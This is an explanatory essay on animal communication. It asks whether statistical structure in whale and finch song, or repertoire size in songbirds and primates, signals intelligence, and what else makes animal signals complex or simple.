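Infants face a similar problem, because speakers do not pause between words. One cue they use is how well each sound predicts the next. In the phrase "pretty baby", "pre" is often followed by "ty", but many syllables can follow "ty". A drop in predictability suggests that a new word has begun.

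Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, applied this idea to eight years of humpback recordings from New Caledonia. For each year, they calculated how often each sound followed every other sound. They cut the song wherever the probability of the next sound fell to less than half that of the sound before it, such as from 0.95 to 0.45. They made an average of 1,562 cuts per year, then counted how often each resulting segment occurred.

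The frequencies of the segments closely fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² measures how well a straight line fits, not whether its slope is −1. The individual sounds and the themes that human listeners had labelled fitted less well. Most earlier animal studies found only a looser version of the law, called Zipf–Mandelbrot, which has an extra parameter that lets the line bend. This may be partly because they counted the wrong units.

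The controls make this study much stronger than the dolphin work. The team shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times, which kept the frequency of every sound but destroyed the order, and repeated the whole analysis each time. None of the shuffled versions fit nearly as well as the real songs. This is a good answer to Miller's monkey, because shuffling the keystrokes of a random text just produces another random text that follows the same law.

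In a second control, they left the songs intact but shifted all the cuts by the same random number of sounds, so the segments had the same lengths but the wrong boundaries. The fit was again clearly worse. The result also held when they changed how large a drop triggered a cut and when they tried two other ways of finding boundaries. Common segments tended to be short, as common words are.

The next test was on the Bengalese finch, a domesticated songbird that learns its song from adults. *Do Birds Learn Like Babies?* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which Simon Kirby, Kazuo Okanoya and colleagues applied the same approach to a few hundred song samples from different stages of the birds' development. The segments again followed Zipf's law, and according to the University of Edinburgh's *Birdsong shows patterns similar to human language*, the pattern was already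 present in the birds' earliest attempts at singing.

A young finch that has barely begun to sing already follows the law, so it is hard to treat the law as a measure of skill.

### Signals that are easy to learn

*Whale song follows the same pattern as human language*, by Allen, Garland and colleagues, argues that two such distantly related species came to share the pattern through culture, meaning behaviour that animals learn from one another. Each generation has to learn the song or language from the one before. Whatever is hard to learn tends to drop out or change, so the system becomes easier to learn over time. Zipf's law may help learners because a few very common segments become familiar quickly, and a learner who recognises one of them also knows where the segment before it ends and the one after it begins.

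Experiments with people support part of this account. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024), Arnon and Kirby had people play a memory game in which they reproduced meaningless sequences, and each person's attempts became the material for the next. Segments with language-like frequencies emerged as the sequences passed along the chain. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) reports a similar experiment that began with random sequences and ran for ten generations. Common segments tended to be short, and this tendency was about as strong as in natural languages. The participants were intelligent, but they were not using the sequences to communicate.

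The abbreviation pattern appeared early in the chains, though, and did not grow stronger over the generations, which suggests that people may find short sequences easier to produce. If the finches' pattern is also there from the first attempts at singing, a young bird may have absorbed it from its tutor, or its own way of producing sounds may create it. Youngblood (2026), in *Zebra finches transform manipulated songs with shuffled syllables to exhibit linguistic laws*, reanalysed an experiment on another species, in which young birds learned from songs with the syllables out of order, and found that the birds turned them into songs that followed linguistic laws. This suggests that learners can do a good deal by themselves, and that many generations of culture may not be necessary.

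Allen and colleagues predict that the pattern will be absent in species that do not learn complex signals from one another. Testing this could help settle the matter, but the whale and finch studies cannot do so because they covered only learned song. Richard Futrell, a computational linguist who was not part of the finch study, told Scientific American that "a million different things" can give rise to Zipf's law, but that the team is gradually building a case for a connection with learning.

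If that case holds up, the law is evidence about how a signal passes from one animal to another, not about how intelligent the animals are. In Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* (2025), Kirby calls it a possible "fingerprint" of culturally evolved systems. The same article says that dogs are thought to have genetically programmed calls. On this theory, a finch's song should follow the law and a dog's barks should not, regardless of which animal is better at solving problems. Learning a song takes a specific cognitive ability, but most of what people mean by intelligence lies outside it.

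### What would show meaning

Nobody knows whether the segments of whale song mean anything to whales. Arnon and colleagues do not claim that they do, and Ellen Garland, a co-author, told Scientific American that "whale song is not a language." The researchers point out that music also follows Zipf's law, although its notes do not have meanings the way words do. It is also unclear whether whales notice the segments.

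Evidence of meaning has to connect the signal to something outside it. A first step is to show that animals use different signals in different situations. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues report that dolphins use their more frequent whistles in more contexts, such as play, feeding and sex, much as common words tend to have more meanings. This may be a sign of meaning, but a common whistle also has more chances to turn up in many contexts.

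Playback experiments provide much better evidence, because the researcher controls the signal and watches how the receiver responds. Bottlenose dolphins have signature whistles, which differ between individuals and help groups stay together. A dolphin that responds to a familiar whistle might be recognising the caller's voice rather than the whistle's contour, its rise and fall in pitch. *Quantifying parameters of bottlenose dolphin signature whistles* (2009) describes a 2006 experiment in which Janik and colleagues removed the voice features and kept the contour. Dolphins still responded to the whistles of familiar animals, so the contour carries information about identity.

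Evidence for something closer to language would need to show that animals understand new combinations of signals. If a dolphin knew one whistle for "fish" and another for "behind", it should search in the right place the first time it heard them together. Humpbacks do not seem to recombine their sounds to express new ideas.

Signature whistles also show how little a frequency count can reveal about meaning. In 2001, McCowan and Diana Reiss, whose method of sorting whistles the 1999 study had built on, used a computerized technique to look for signature whistles. They found none in nine of 12 captive dolphins and argued that earlier researchers had used biased data. *Facts about signature whistles of bottlenose dolphins, Tursiops truncatus* disputes this, citing five decades of evidence from wild and captive animals. The playback experiment supported the existence of signature whistles without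 anyone having to count how common each whistle was.

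## Do animals with more complex signals do better on tests of cognition?

Researchers cannot tell from recordings alone whether animals with more complex songs also have better cognition, so they have to measure it separately, usually with puzzles that have food as the reward. They can compare species or individuals of the same species, and so far the two kinds of comparison have produced different results.

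### Songbirds and puzzles

The strongest evidence for a link comes from a comparison of species. Audet, Couture and Jarvis (2023), in *Songbird species that display more-complex vocal learning are better problem-solvers*, tested 214 birds of 23 species, catching most of the birds in nets at a field station in New York. Twenty-one of the species were songbirds, which can learn sounds by imitation, an ability called vocal learning that the other two species, the mourning dove and the eastern phoebe, lack.

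Each bird went without food overnight and worked through seven tasks over six days. In four of the tasks it had to remove, pierce or pull part of a device to reach seeds or worms, and its problem-solving score was the average number of trials it needed. Another task, a common test of self-control, put food behind a transparent barrier, so the bird had to go round instead of pecking straight at it. The bird also had to learn which of two colours marked the food (associative learning). The next day the researchers switched the colours, and the bird had to learn the opposite (reversal learning).

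The team took each species' repertoire of songs and calls from 80 publications. They also recorded whether the species mimics others and whether it keeps learning new sounds throughout life.

Species with larger repertoires needed fewer trials to solve the four obstacle problems. Excluding eight species for which the team had tested only one or two birds each, the rank correlation between repertoire size and problem-solving was 0.779. A rank correlation is 1 if the species come in exactly the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With only 15 species left, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.92, but even the low end would be a substantial correlation. A combined score for repertoire, mimicry and lifelong learning correlated slightly more strongly with problem-solving, at 0.846. Species with larger repertoires also had larger brains for their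 body size.

Repertoire size did not correlate significantly with associative learning, reversal learning or self-control. The only hint of a link with any of these was that lifelong learners did slightly better at reversal learning. Using repertoire size to pick out the species that learn colours fastest would probably work no better than guessing.

Audet and colleagues regard problem-solving as one of the most complex of these abilities, so a supporter of the link could argue that problem-solving matters most. But a bird can also get past an obstacle by being bold, so the team timed how long each bird took to feed after a person had disturbed it, and how much longer it took with an unfamiliar object nearby. Shy birds did worse on the obstacle problems but better on reversal learning and self-control. The link between repertoire and problem-solving remained after the team controlled for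 both kinds of caution, body weight and how closely the species were related. Their models did not include beak shape or strength, which might also help with piercing and pulling.

The result could depend heavily on which sounds researchers count, as crows and their relatives show. According to *Spontaneous vocal coordination of vocalizations to water noise in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, these birds do well on a wide range of cognitive tests, yet other biologists have called them "songbirds without songs", so counting only songs would underrate them badly. Audet and colleagues counted both songs and calls, and the total was more strongly linked to problem-solving than either count alone.

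### Primate brains and call counts

For primates, researchers have compared repertoires with brain size instead of test scores. They usually measure brain size as endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. Brain size is only a proxy for cognition, so these studies are a less direct test than the one on birds.

*Evolution of primate vocal repertoires* (Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre, 2026) gathers figures for 42 nonhuman species. The averages for the main groups do not suggest that bigger brains go with more calls.

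| Group | Number of species | Endocranial volume (cm³) | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 4 | 404 | 13.4 |
| Old World monkeys | 15 | 89 | 17.3 |
| New World monkeys | 11 | 29 | 15.8 |
| Lemurs, lorises and their relatives | 12 | 17 | 10.9 |

The New World monkeys include six species of marmosets and tamarins, whose endocranial volume averages just 9 cubic centimetres. They have 17 calls on average, more than the great apes.

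Group averages can hide a pattern among species, so Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre also ran a statistical analysis that allowed for body size, shared ancestry and how much scientists had studied each species. Brain size did not significantly predict repertoire size. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.212). The only significant predictor was conflict within the group. A species one standard deviation higher on conflict had, on average, about half a standard deviation more calls (standardised coefficient 0.484).

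Brain size could still matter indirectly. In the same analysis, species with larger brains lived in larger groups (0.438), and larger groups had more conflict (0.402). Multiplying the coefficients along this chain gives a rough estimate of the indirect effect:

0.438 × 0.402 × 0.484 ≈ 0.085

If the chain is real, increasing brain size by one standard deviation would increase repertoire size by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The method tests each link separately, so it cannot confirm the whole chain.

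The call counts are unstable. Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre started from a survey published in 2005 and looked for newer studies of the same species. They changed the figures for 13 of the 42 species, lowering eight and raising five, and the average for those 13 fell from 18.1 calls to 12.6. Earlier observers had often split a continuous range of calls into several types. Newer studies, many of which use machine learning to group calls by their sound, tend to find fewer types. In other species, earlier observers had missed some calls.

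Revising the call count for one species can change the ranking of whole groups. The four great apes in the sample are gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans and, apparently, bonobos. Dunn and Smaers (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Vocal Repertoire in Primates*, give the older figure for bonobos, at least 38 calls. Restoring that figure would raise the great-ape average above the Old World monkeys' 17.3. The statistical analysis is less sensitive to such revisions, since Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre got consistent results when they repeated it with the original counts. They call repertoire size an "imperfect proxy" even for the complexity of communication, because it leaves out how animals combine and vary their calls.

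The result was similar in lemurs. In *Coevolution of social and communicative complexity in lemurs*, Fichtel and Kappeler (2022) found no link between brain size and the number of calls in 23 species (p = 0.553), although species in larger groups had more calls. They had the same problem with counting calls, as studies of the black lemur had reported anywhere from 7 to 16.

Fichtel and Kappeler do not find it surprising that repertoire size doesn't correlate with brain size in primates. Nonhuman primates are largely born with their calls, and they mainly learn when to use them and how to interpret those of others. If so, a count of calls leaves out the part of primate communication that depends most on cognition. A songbird's repertoire, by contrast, partly reflects how much the bird has learned. This difference might explain why repertoire size does correlate with problem-solving and brain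 size in songbirds.

Dunn and Smaers did find a link between repertoire size and the size of particular parts of the primate brain. They measured three cortical association areas, which combine information from the senses and help to control voluntary behaviour, relative to the regions where information from the senses first arrives. They reasoned that this relative size reflects how much processing the brain does for a given amount of input. Species with relatively larger association areas had larger repertoires, even after the researchers allowed for group size. They found no such link for the whole brain or for the neocortex, the outer layer that contains these areas.

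This is the best evidence from primates that repertoire size is related to higher cognition. But it appears to come from only 13 species, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers used the absolute sizes of the areas. It also predates the recount.

### Singers of the same species

Females of many songbird species prefer males with more complex songs. According to the cognitive capacity hypothesis, this is because a complex song is a sign of general ability, so a female who chooses a good singer also gets a mate who is good at finding food and avoiding predators. MacKinlay and Shaw, in *Evaluating whether song can signal an individual’s cognitive ability*, explain that this seems plausible because genes and early development affect both song learning and other cognitive processes.

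The first direct test of the hypothesis, *Song complexity correlates with learning ability in zebra finch males* (Boogert, Giraldeau and Lefebvre, 2008), found that males with more elements in their song phrase needed fewer trials to complete a foraging task. The finches had to get seeds from ten wells in a wooden block. The researchers first placed the lids beside the wells, then moved them over the wells in stages until each lid fitted tightly and the bird had to flip it off. The correlation was 0.53 in 26 birds, so differences in song accounted for 28% of the variation in learning scores.

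The study also measured the phrase's duration and its number of distinct elements, but neither improved the prediction of learning speed. One male's phrase had 13 elements but only nine distinct ones, because he repeated four. Faster learning was associated with the total number of elements, including repeats, although the number of distinct elements is closer to what most people would call complexity.

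Most later studies have not found the link. *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance* (Derégnaucourt, Le Maguer and Geberzahn, 2026) lists ten earlier studies that compared individuals of one species, including the 2008 experiment.

| Relationship between song and cognition | Number of studies | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | Zebra finch, European starling |
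| None | 5 | Zebra finch, song sparrow, swamp sparrow, satin bowerbird, black-capped chickadee |
| Positive on one task, negative on another | 1 | Song sparrow |
| Negative | 1 | Song sparrow |
| Different from year to year | 1 | Song sparrow |

Neeltje Boogert, who led the 2008 experiment, also took part in a follow-up that found no link in the same species. Templeton, Laland and Boogert (2014), in *Does song complexity correlate with problem-solving performance in flocks of zebra finches?*, tested 51 males in three flocks, because zebra finches do almost everything in groups. The birds had to flip lids, go through a hole in a barrier and try unfamiliar foods. Song complexity did not predict how quickly they did any of these tasks. Males that never flipped a lid had more complex songs than those that did.

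Templeton and colleagues calculated that they had a 96.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found in 2008. But small first studies often overestimate effects. If the true correlation were 0.3, a simple test on the 35 birds in their main analysis would detect it only about 40% of the time. The follow-up also tested birds in flocks, where they can copy one another or steal food, so it did not repeat the original conditions exactly.

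The team suggests that stress may explain the original result. A hard start in life can leave a zebra finch with a simpler song and may also make it more sensitive to stress as an adult. Zebra finches are sociable and find being tested alone stressful, so a male with a simple song might have done badly because isolation upset him, whatever his ability to learn. Templeton and colleagues describe how early hardship was also involved in the positive result in starlings, where males that had experienced stress while growing up sang shorter bouts and did worse on a spatial task than males that had not.

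Derégnaucourt and colleagues controlled for the fact that some birds grow up hearing richer songs than others. They started a colony with ten males selected for singing close copies of the same song, then studied 44 males born there. The young males' songs still varied widely, with similarity to the original ranging from 29% to 97% and the number of elements from 4 to 18.

Each bird first learned to lift lids off wells, then learned which of two lid colours hid the seeds, and finally had to switch to the other colour. None of the song measures predicted how many trials a bird needed at any stage. For the number of elements, the measure that had predicted performance in 2008, the correlations were −0.04, 0.01 and −0.00. With 44 birds, results this close to zero make a true correlation near 0.53 very unlikely. An opaque partition separated each bird from its cage mates during the test, so isolation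 alone does not seem to produce the link. However, these birds had all grown up in comfortable conditions, so they may have differed little in early stress.

A young male could be an excellent learner and still get a low similarity score if he perfectly copied an adult whose own song had drifted from the original. This limitation does not affect the result for the number of elements.

### Tests that disagree with themselves

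Four of the ten earlier studies used song sparrows, and their results contradict one another. In *Song repertoire size in male song sparrows correlates with detour reaching*, Boogert, Anderson and colleagues found that males with larger repertoires were better at getting around a barrier to reach food. Templeton and colleagues reported that the same males were worse at reversal learning, and another team found that males with larger repertoires were worse at spatial learning.

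*Song learning and cognitive ability are not consistently related in a songbird* (Anderson, 2016) reports tests on 19 hand-raised males. None of the 15 simple correlations between three song measures and five cognitive tests was significant. After the researchers controlled for fear of novelty and nest of origin, better song was associated with better reversal and spatial learning but worse performance on the barrier task, the opposite of the earlier findings on all three tasks.

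Part of the problem may lie in the cognitive tests. Soha, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Performance on tests of cognitive ability is not repeatable across years*, gave the same 18 male song sparrows a set of tests once a year for three years. As the title says, a bird that did well one year did not reliably do well the next. A correlation with such a score will look weaker than it really is. The standard formula is

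observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of song score × reliability of test score)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Suppose the true correlation between song and learning ability is 0.5, researchers measure song perfectly, and the learning test has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22. Detecting a correlation that small four times out of five would take more than 150 birds. The zebra finch and sparrow studies with known sample sizes used between 18 and 51 birds.

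*Song is not a reliable signal of general cognitive ability* (DuBois, Nowicki and colleagues, 2018) compared five measures of song with five cognitive tests in 49 swamp sparrows. None of the song measures predicted any of the test scores. Nowicki had helped develop the hypothesis that song reveals cognitive ability. According to Science News' *Male birds’ sexy songs may not advertise their brains after all*, he described the results as a hodgepodge that finally disproved his old idea.

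Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Birdsong learning, avian cognition and the evolution of language*, concluded from a review of the evidence that song learning is a separate module, meaning a specialised ability with its own brain circuits. They point out that songbirds' scores on different cognitive tests do not consistently correlate with each other either. Rindy Anderson, in a statement from Florida Atlantic University, contrasts this with people, who tend to do well on many kinds of task if they do well on one. If songbirds have no such general ability, their songs cannot be a sign of it.

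Low correlations between tasks could mean that birds have separate cognitive abilities, but unreliable tests would also produce them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to give each bird the same task more than once. If abilities are separate, a bird's scores on the same task should agree with each other but not with its scores on different tasks. In the song sparrows, scores on the same task did not agree from year to year, so the low correlations between tasks are hard to interpret. Song may still be a poor guide to an individual bird's intelligence, but these studies cannot show that the two are unrelated.

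### How a link between species can vanish within them

The results from 23 species and from single species can both be right. In a hypothetical test, four birds from each of three species each try ten puzzles. Within each species, two birds have slightly more songs than the other two.

| Species | Birds with fewer songs | Birds with more songs | Species average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 songs each; solve 1 and 3 puzzles | 6 songs each; solve 1 and 3 puzzles | 5 songs, 2 puzzles |
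| B | 14 songs each; solve 4 and 6 puzzles | 16 songs each; solve 4 and 6 puzzles | 15 songs, 5 puzzles |
| C | 24 songs each; solve 7 and 9 puzzles | 26 songs each; solve 7 and 9 puzzles | 25 songs, 8 puzzles |

The three species averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between species is 1. Within each species, birds with more songs solve as many puzzles as birds with fewer, so the correlation is 0. A researcher who plotted all 12 birds on one graph without marking the species would find a correlation of 0.92, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that birds with more songs solve more puzzles within a species too.

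This can happen because species and individuals differ for different reasons. Evolution may have favoured both a large repertoire and good problem-solving in some species, or the same genes may affect both, as Audet and colleagues suggest. Two males of one species share most of that inheritance, so differences between them may depend more on what they ate as chicks, which adults they heard or how they cope with stress.

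Studies can also miss a weak link within species because individuals differ so little. Between the species in the table, each extra song goes with 0.3 more puzzles solved. If the same were true within species, birds with two extra songs would solve only 0.6 more puzzles on average. With individual scores still varying by one puzzle either way, the correlation would be about 0.29, which a study of 20 or 40 birds could easily miss. Audet and colleagues think the larger differences between species are a major reason they found a clear link. They also scored birds on their first encounter with a problem, whereas some earlier studies trained birds to solve a problem and then measured how well they could repeat the solution.

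A songbird species' repertoire is some evidence of how well its members solve problems, but comparing the repertoires of two birds of the same species is not a reliable way to tell which one solves problems better.

### What female finches prefer

Female zebra finches may be able to identify good problem-solvers by their songs, even if counting song elements does not. Howell, Anderson and Derryberry (2020), in *Female zebra finches prefer the songs of males*, gave 25 males a lid-lifting task and paired the songs of the six fastest learners with those of six males that never solved it. They tested 15 females that had never met or heard these males. Each female's cage had two perches that played songs when she hopped on them, one from a male that had solved the task and the other from a male that had not. The researchers switched which perch played which song every day.

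The females chose the solvers' songs about 59% of the time, compared with about 71% for their own species' song over a sparrow's. They preferred the solver's song in all six pairs, though only by 52% to 48% in the closest pair. If their preferences were unrelated to problem-solving, they would favor the solver's song in all six pairs about one time in 64.

The solvers' songs were not significantly more complex than the other males' on any of five measures. They had an average of 5.33 distinct elements, against 5.5 for the other males. They had more phrases, 5.83 against 4, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.012, with a threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had made stricter because they were testing five measures). With only six pairs, the researchers had a 19% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation.

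If the difference in phrases is real, it mainly reflects how much the males sang, since a zebra finch repeats the same sequence of sounds from phrase to phrase. Similarly, in the 2008 study the total number of elements predicted learning, and counting the distinct ones did not improve the prediction. A female who listened for quantity or stamina might choose a good problem-solver without attending to complexity.

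She might also be hearing something these counts don't measure. Howell and colleagues suggest fine details of the sound, such as the relative loudness of its harmonics (the higher frequencies that give a note its tone). Zebra finches' calls carry information in details like these.

It is also unclear what the females were choosing. The males that failed took an average of 19.5 trials to start feeding reliably from the unfamiliar block, compared with 6 for the solvers. One bird that never fed reliably accounts for much of the gap, and the difference was not statistically significant, but the males that failed may have been more timid, not slower to learn. A healthy or confident male might both sing more attractively and tackle a strange object sooner. Researchers could alter one feature of a solver's song at a time to see which changes make it less attractive to females.

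## If not intelligence, what makes signals complex or simple?

A signal can become more elaborate simply because receivers respond better to elaborate signals. Male túngara frogs attract females with a whine, to which they can add one or more short "chucks". According to Beecher, chucks attract more females but also frog-eating bats. *Redefining animal signaling* (Owren, Rendall and Ryan, 2010) traces the attraction to the female's inner ear, where one organ is most sensitive near the main frequency of the whine and another near that of the chuck. Females of related species prefer calls with chucks even when their own males never make them. So the sensitivity probably came first, and males evolved a sound that exploited it.

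Competition between males can have a similar effect. Freeberg and colleagues describe a comparison of nine wren species, in which males of highly polygynous species, where one male may have several mates, had much larger song repertoires than males of more monogamous ones. In another comparison, of 122 territorial lizard species, those with small home ranges added more kinds of posture to their displays, perhaps because close neighbours clash more often.

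An elaborate song may also advertise good health. Beecher cites evidence that song sparrows with larger repertoires have stronger immune responses. But it is often hard to show why a particular song is complex. *Structural Design Principles of Complex Bird Songs* (Sasahara, Cody and colleagues, 2012) reports 182 phrase types in 20 minutes of song from one California thrasher. The researchers write that no experiment has conclusively shown that such songs evolved because females like complexity or because it reveals a male's quality. Each idea has support in some species and negative results in others.

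Distance and noise limit how much detail is worth adding to a signal. Suppose an animal has eight equally common calls, so each can convey up to 3 bits. If the calls form four pairs, and distant listeners can't tell the two calls in a pair apart, a call can convey at most 2 bits to them, and four clearly different calls would work just as well. This may be why the anoles' head-bobs are plainer towards distant rivals. Owren and colleagues point out that mating calls are often loud, repetitive and resistant to distortion, and that many primate alarm calls are short and start abruptly, which makes them easy to notice and locate.

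Habitat may also affect whether calls are distinct or blend into one another. *Vocal complexity in the long calls of Bornean orangutans* cites a proposal that distinct calls are easier to recognise in dense vegetation, while animals in open country can use intermediate sounds because listeners can also see the caller. If so, two equally intelligent species could have very different repertoire sizes, and the one in open country might score lower because its calls are harder to separate into types.

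### The finch that nobody bred for its song

The Bengalese finch offers a natural experiment on some of these causes. It is a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, a small brown bird that first came to Japan from China in 1763. Breeders wanted birds that had attractive plumage, bred successfully and would raise the chicks of other species. The finch's song also changed, although historical records contain no evidence that breeders selected for it.

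Okanoya (2012), in *Behavioural Factors Governing Song Complexity in Bengalese Finches*, reports that the two birds have similar numbers of note types, 9.3 on average in the domesticated finch and 8.4 in the wild munia. The difference is in the order, which Okanoya measured with a linearity index:

linearity = number of note types / number of different transitions between notes

A bird that repeats eight notes in a fixed order has eight transitions, counting the one from the last note back to the first, so its index is 1. If any note can follow any note, including itself, there are 64 possible transitions and the index falls to 0.125. Wild munias averaged 0.61 and Bengalese finches 0.33. Given their numbers of notes, that is roughly 14 different transitions for the wild bird and 28 for the domesticated one. The two have almost the same number of notes, so repertoire size would barely show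 this change.

One explanation is that wild munias need a song that identifies their species. A female who chooses a male of a closely related species may have infertile young, and a simple, uniform song makes that mistake less likely. Okanoya describes preliminary data from three populations in Taiwan, where songs were more fixed where munias more often shared their colonies with a related species. In captivity, breeders choose the pairs, so a male with an unusual song can still mate.

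Okanoya and a colleague also swapped eggs between wild munias and domesticated Bengalese finches. Munia chicks shared 98% of their notes with munia fathers but only 82% with Bengalese foster fathers. Bengalese chicks shared 94% with Bengalese fathers and 92% with munia foster fathers. The domesticated birds seem to have lost a bias towards one kind of song, which would allow more variety to develop. The wild birds copied their own fathers at least as well as the domesticated birds did, so their simpler song is not a sign of poor learning.

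Female preferences may have increased the complexity further. Breeders would have kept the pairs that bred well, and a stimulating song could help a pair breed. Females that heard phrases in a varied but rule-governed order carried more nesting material than those that heard one phrase repeated or no song. A random order of notes worked no better than the simple song, although it was less predictable. But each of the three main groups had only four females. In another experiment, eight females could choose a song by sitting on one of two perches. Four chose the complex song, one chose the simple song and three showed no preference.

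Other research gives this explanation less support. *Mate Choice in Adult Female Bengalese Finches* describes the evidence on complexity as inconsistent. In *Female finches prefer courtship signals indicating male vigor and neuromuscular ability*, Dunning, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested the complexity of notes and sequences alongside other features, such as pitch and tempo. They concluded that females prefer signs of vigour and neuromuscular control.

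Lower stress may also have played a part. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* cites evidence that Bengalese finches have less of the stress hormone corticosterone than munias, even munias raised in captivity. High levels of this hormone can impair the development of the brain's song system and lead to a simpler song. *To Tame a Songbird* (Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of 11 birds of each kind and found signs of selection on genes related to stress and aggression in the munias. These signs were weaker or absent in the finches. This fits the idea that domestication relaxed some pressures of life in the wild, but it does not show that the same genes affected the song.

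Several conditions changed at once during domestication, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. None of the explanations requires the Bengalese finch to be more intelligent than its wild ancestor.

### Larger groups and more varied calls

According to the social complexity hypothesis, animals need more complex signals when they have more relationships to manage. The number of possible pairs in a group of n animals is

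n(n − 1) / 2

Two birds make one pair, four make six, and six make 15, so the number of relationships grows much faster than the group.

Todd Freeberg tested the hypothesis by keeping Carolina chickadees in flocks of two, four or six. After about a month, birds in larger flocks used more varied notes and note combinations, which gave their calls a higher entropy. Recordings of wild chickadees showed a similar difference between small and large groups. A chickadee is unlikely to become much more intelligent from a month with four extra companions, so this is good evidence that signal complexity can change without a matching change in intelligence.

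*Linking social complexity and vocal complexity* (Krams, Krama and colleagues, 2012) analysed 100 consecutive calls from each of six birds in that experiment. Each bird produced between 32 and 65 different calls, and new ones were still appearing near the end. The paper also lists studies in which the notes varied with predators, food or flight, and playback experiments in which listeners responded differently to different calls. So some of the variety is useful to chickadees. But Freeberg and colleagues acknowledge that the flock experiment did not examine how the extra variety in larger groups affected the birds' interactions.

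Comparisons of species give some support to the hypothesis that social complexity makes signals more complex. Across 22 species of marmots, prairie dogs and ground squirrels, those with a wider range of social roles had more types of alarm call. In eight bat species, the calls of lost infants contained more information in species with larger colonies, probably because a mother in a huge colony has to pick out her own pup. Other bat calls show little link with social complexity, so the need to recognise individuals may have made infants' calls more complex without affecting the rest.

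Researchers do not agree on how to measure either kind of complexity. Group size is easy to count, but a huge herd of grazing animals may have much simpler relationships than a small baboon troop. Freeberg and colleagues treat egalitarian groups as more complex than groups with a strict hierarchy, because either member of a pair may dominate the other on a given day. Other researchers have argued the opposite, because animals in a strict hierarchy may have to work out who outranks whom. Signals are also hard to count, as the changing figures for primates show. Researchers who use different measures can reach different conclusions about the same animals.

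Varied calls could also have come first, evolving for some other reason and then making larger groups possible. Group life may favour intelligence as well, because animals benefit from remembering past encounters and keeping track of relationships between others. If so, species with complex signals would tend to be more intelligent because group life favours both traits. Signal complexity would still be a poor guide to which member of a group is the most intelligent, or to how intelligent an animal from a solitary species is.

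Signal complexity may also depend on the situation. *Social uncertainty promotes signal complexity during approaches in wild chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees and mangabeys, a kind of monkey, use more complex signals when approaching others under social uncertainty. The same chimpanzee might therefore seem like a simpler communicator if recorded among close companions.

### Nine songs and three messages

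A large repertoire can look like a large vocabulary. A male song sparrow typically has about nine songs, which are as different from one another as songs from nine different males. Beecher describes how neighbouring males in western populations use their songs in disputes over territory.

Suppose a male has songs A to I and shares A, B and C with a neighbour. He sings B towards the neighbour. If the neighbour sings B back, he is making a mild threat. If he sings A or C, he shows that he recognises the male but does not escalate the dispute. If he sings a song they do not share, he reduces the tension. Beecher translates these replies roughly as "back off", "I hear you and know who you are" and "I'm busy now".

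No song has a fixed meaning in this system. Song B is a threat only as a reply to song B, and the male may share a different set of songs with another neighbour. If he used all nine songs equally often and at random, each choice would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, but a choice among three messages can convey at most 1.58 bits. The larger figure overstates how much he can say, and neither figure measures what he has to remember, including which songs he shares with which neighbour.

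Biologists disagree about why song sparrows have so many songs. One idea is that a male with nine songs may be able to match most of his neighbours. Another is that variety stops listeners from getting used to a song and ignoring it. Beecher supports this second idea with marsh wrens, which have larger repertoires and switch songs faster where they live at higher densities. Song sparrows fit it less well because they repeat one song many times before switching. According to Beecher, none of the main theories about repertoires treats the songs as separate messages.

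### Why capable animals can have simple signals

Listeners can learn a lot from a simple signal if they already know something about the situation. Imagine a monkey with only two calls, one for food and one for danger. In the trees, food means figs and danger means an eagle; on the ground, food means roots and danger means a leopard. If all four are equally likely, a listener needs 2 bits to know which the caller has found. The call provides 1 bit and the caller's location provides the other, so two calls are enough.

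Real monkeys also use context to interpret calls. *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication* (Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues, 2010) describes how vervets respond to an eagle alarm according to where they are. Those on the ground look up or run into a bush, those in trees may come down, and those already in bushes usually do nothing. A baboon's response to a grunt depends partly on its previous interaction with the caller and on the caller's relationship to other baboons the listener has recently dealt with.

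Diana monkeys seem to remember what a call was about. They normally give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl. If they have already heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same place, they do not call at the growl, but they do if the earlier alarm was for an eagle. The growl and the leopard alarm sound very different, so the monkeys appear to connect them through the leopard. Counting the species' calls would not measure this ability.

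Some animals can also understand much more than they express in their own signals. Kanzi, a bonobo, responded correctly to new spoken requests such as "Can you put the pine needles in the refrigerator?" Trained dolphins could distinguish an instruction to take a ball to a hoop from one to take the hoop to the ball. Beecher argues from these cases that some animals have much of the cognitive ability needed for a simple language.

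Monkeys may have limited control over their calls. Owren and colleagues argue that emotional circuits below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, largely control calling, while listening also engages the cortex. Infant vervets give recognisable alarm calls before they know how to respond to those of others. They may give the eagle alarm at a falling leaf, but not the leopard alarm. Giving roughly the right call therefore seems to take less understanding than responding well to one.

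Beecher argues that animals lack languages because senders and receivers usually have different interests. A male courting a female wants her to accept him, but she may do better to keep looking. If he could make detailed claims about himself, she would have little reason to believe them. She does better to attend to signals that are hard to fake, so he gains little from a richer code. In many frogs, for example, larger males have deeper voices, which a small male cannot easily imitate.

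Honeybees have almost no such conflict over food, because the dancer and her audience are sisters working for the same colony. According to Beecher, this is why they can share precise locations despite their simple nervous systems. Early humans also depended heavily on one another for hunting, gathering and raising children, even when they were not close relatives. Beecher thinks language needed this shared interest as well as cognitive ability and a need to communicate about many things. Bonobos and dolphins may have the cognitive ability but share less interest with one another than early humans did.

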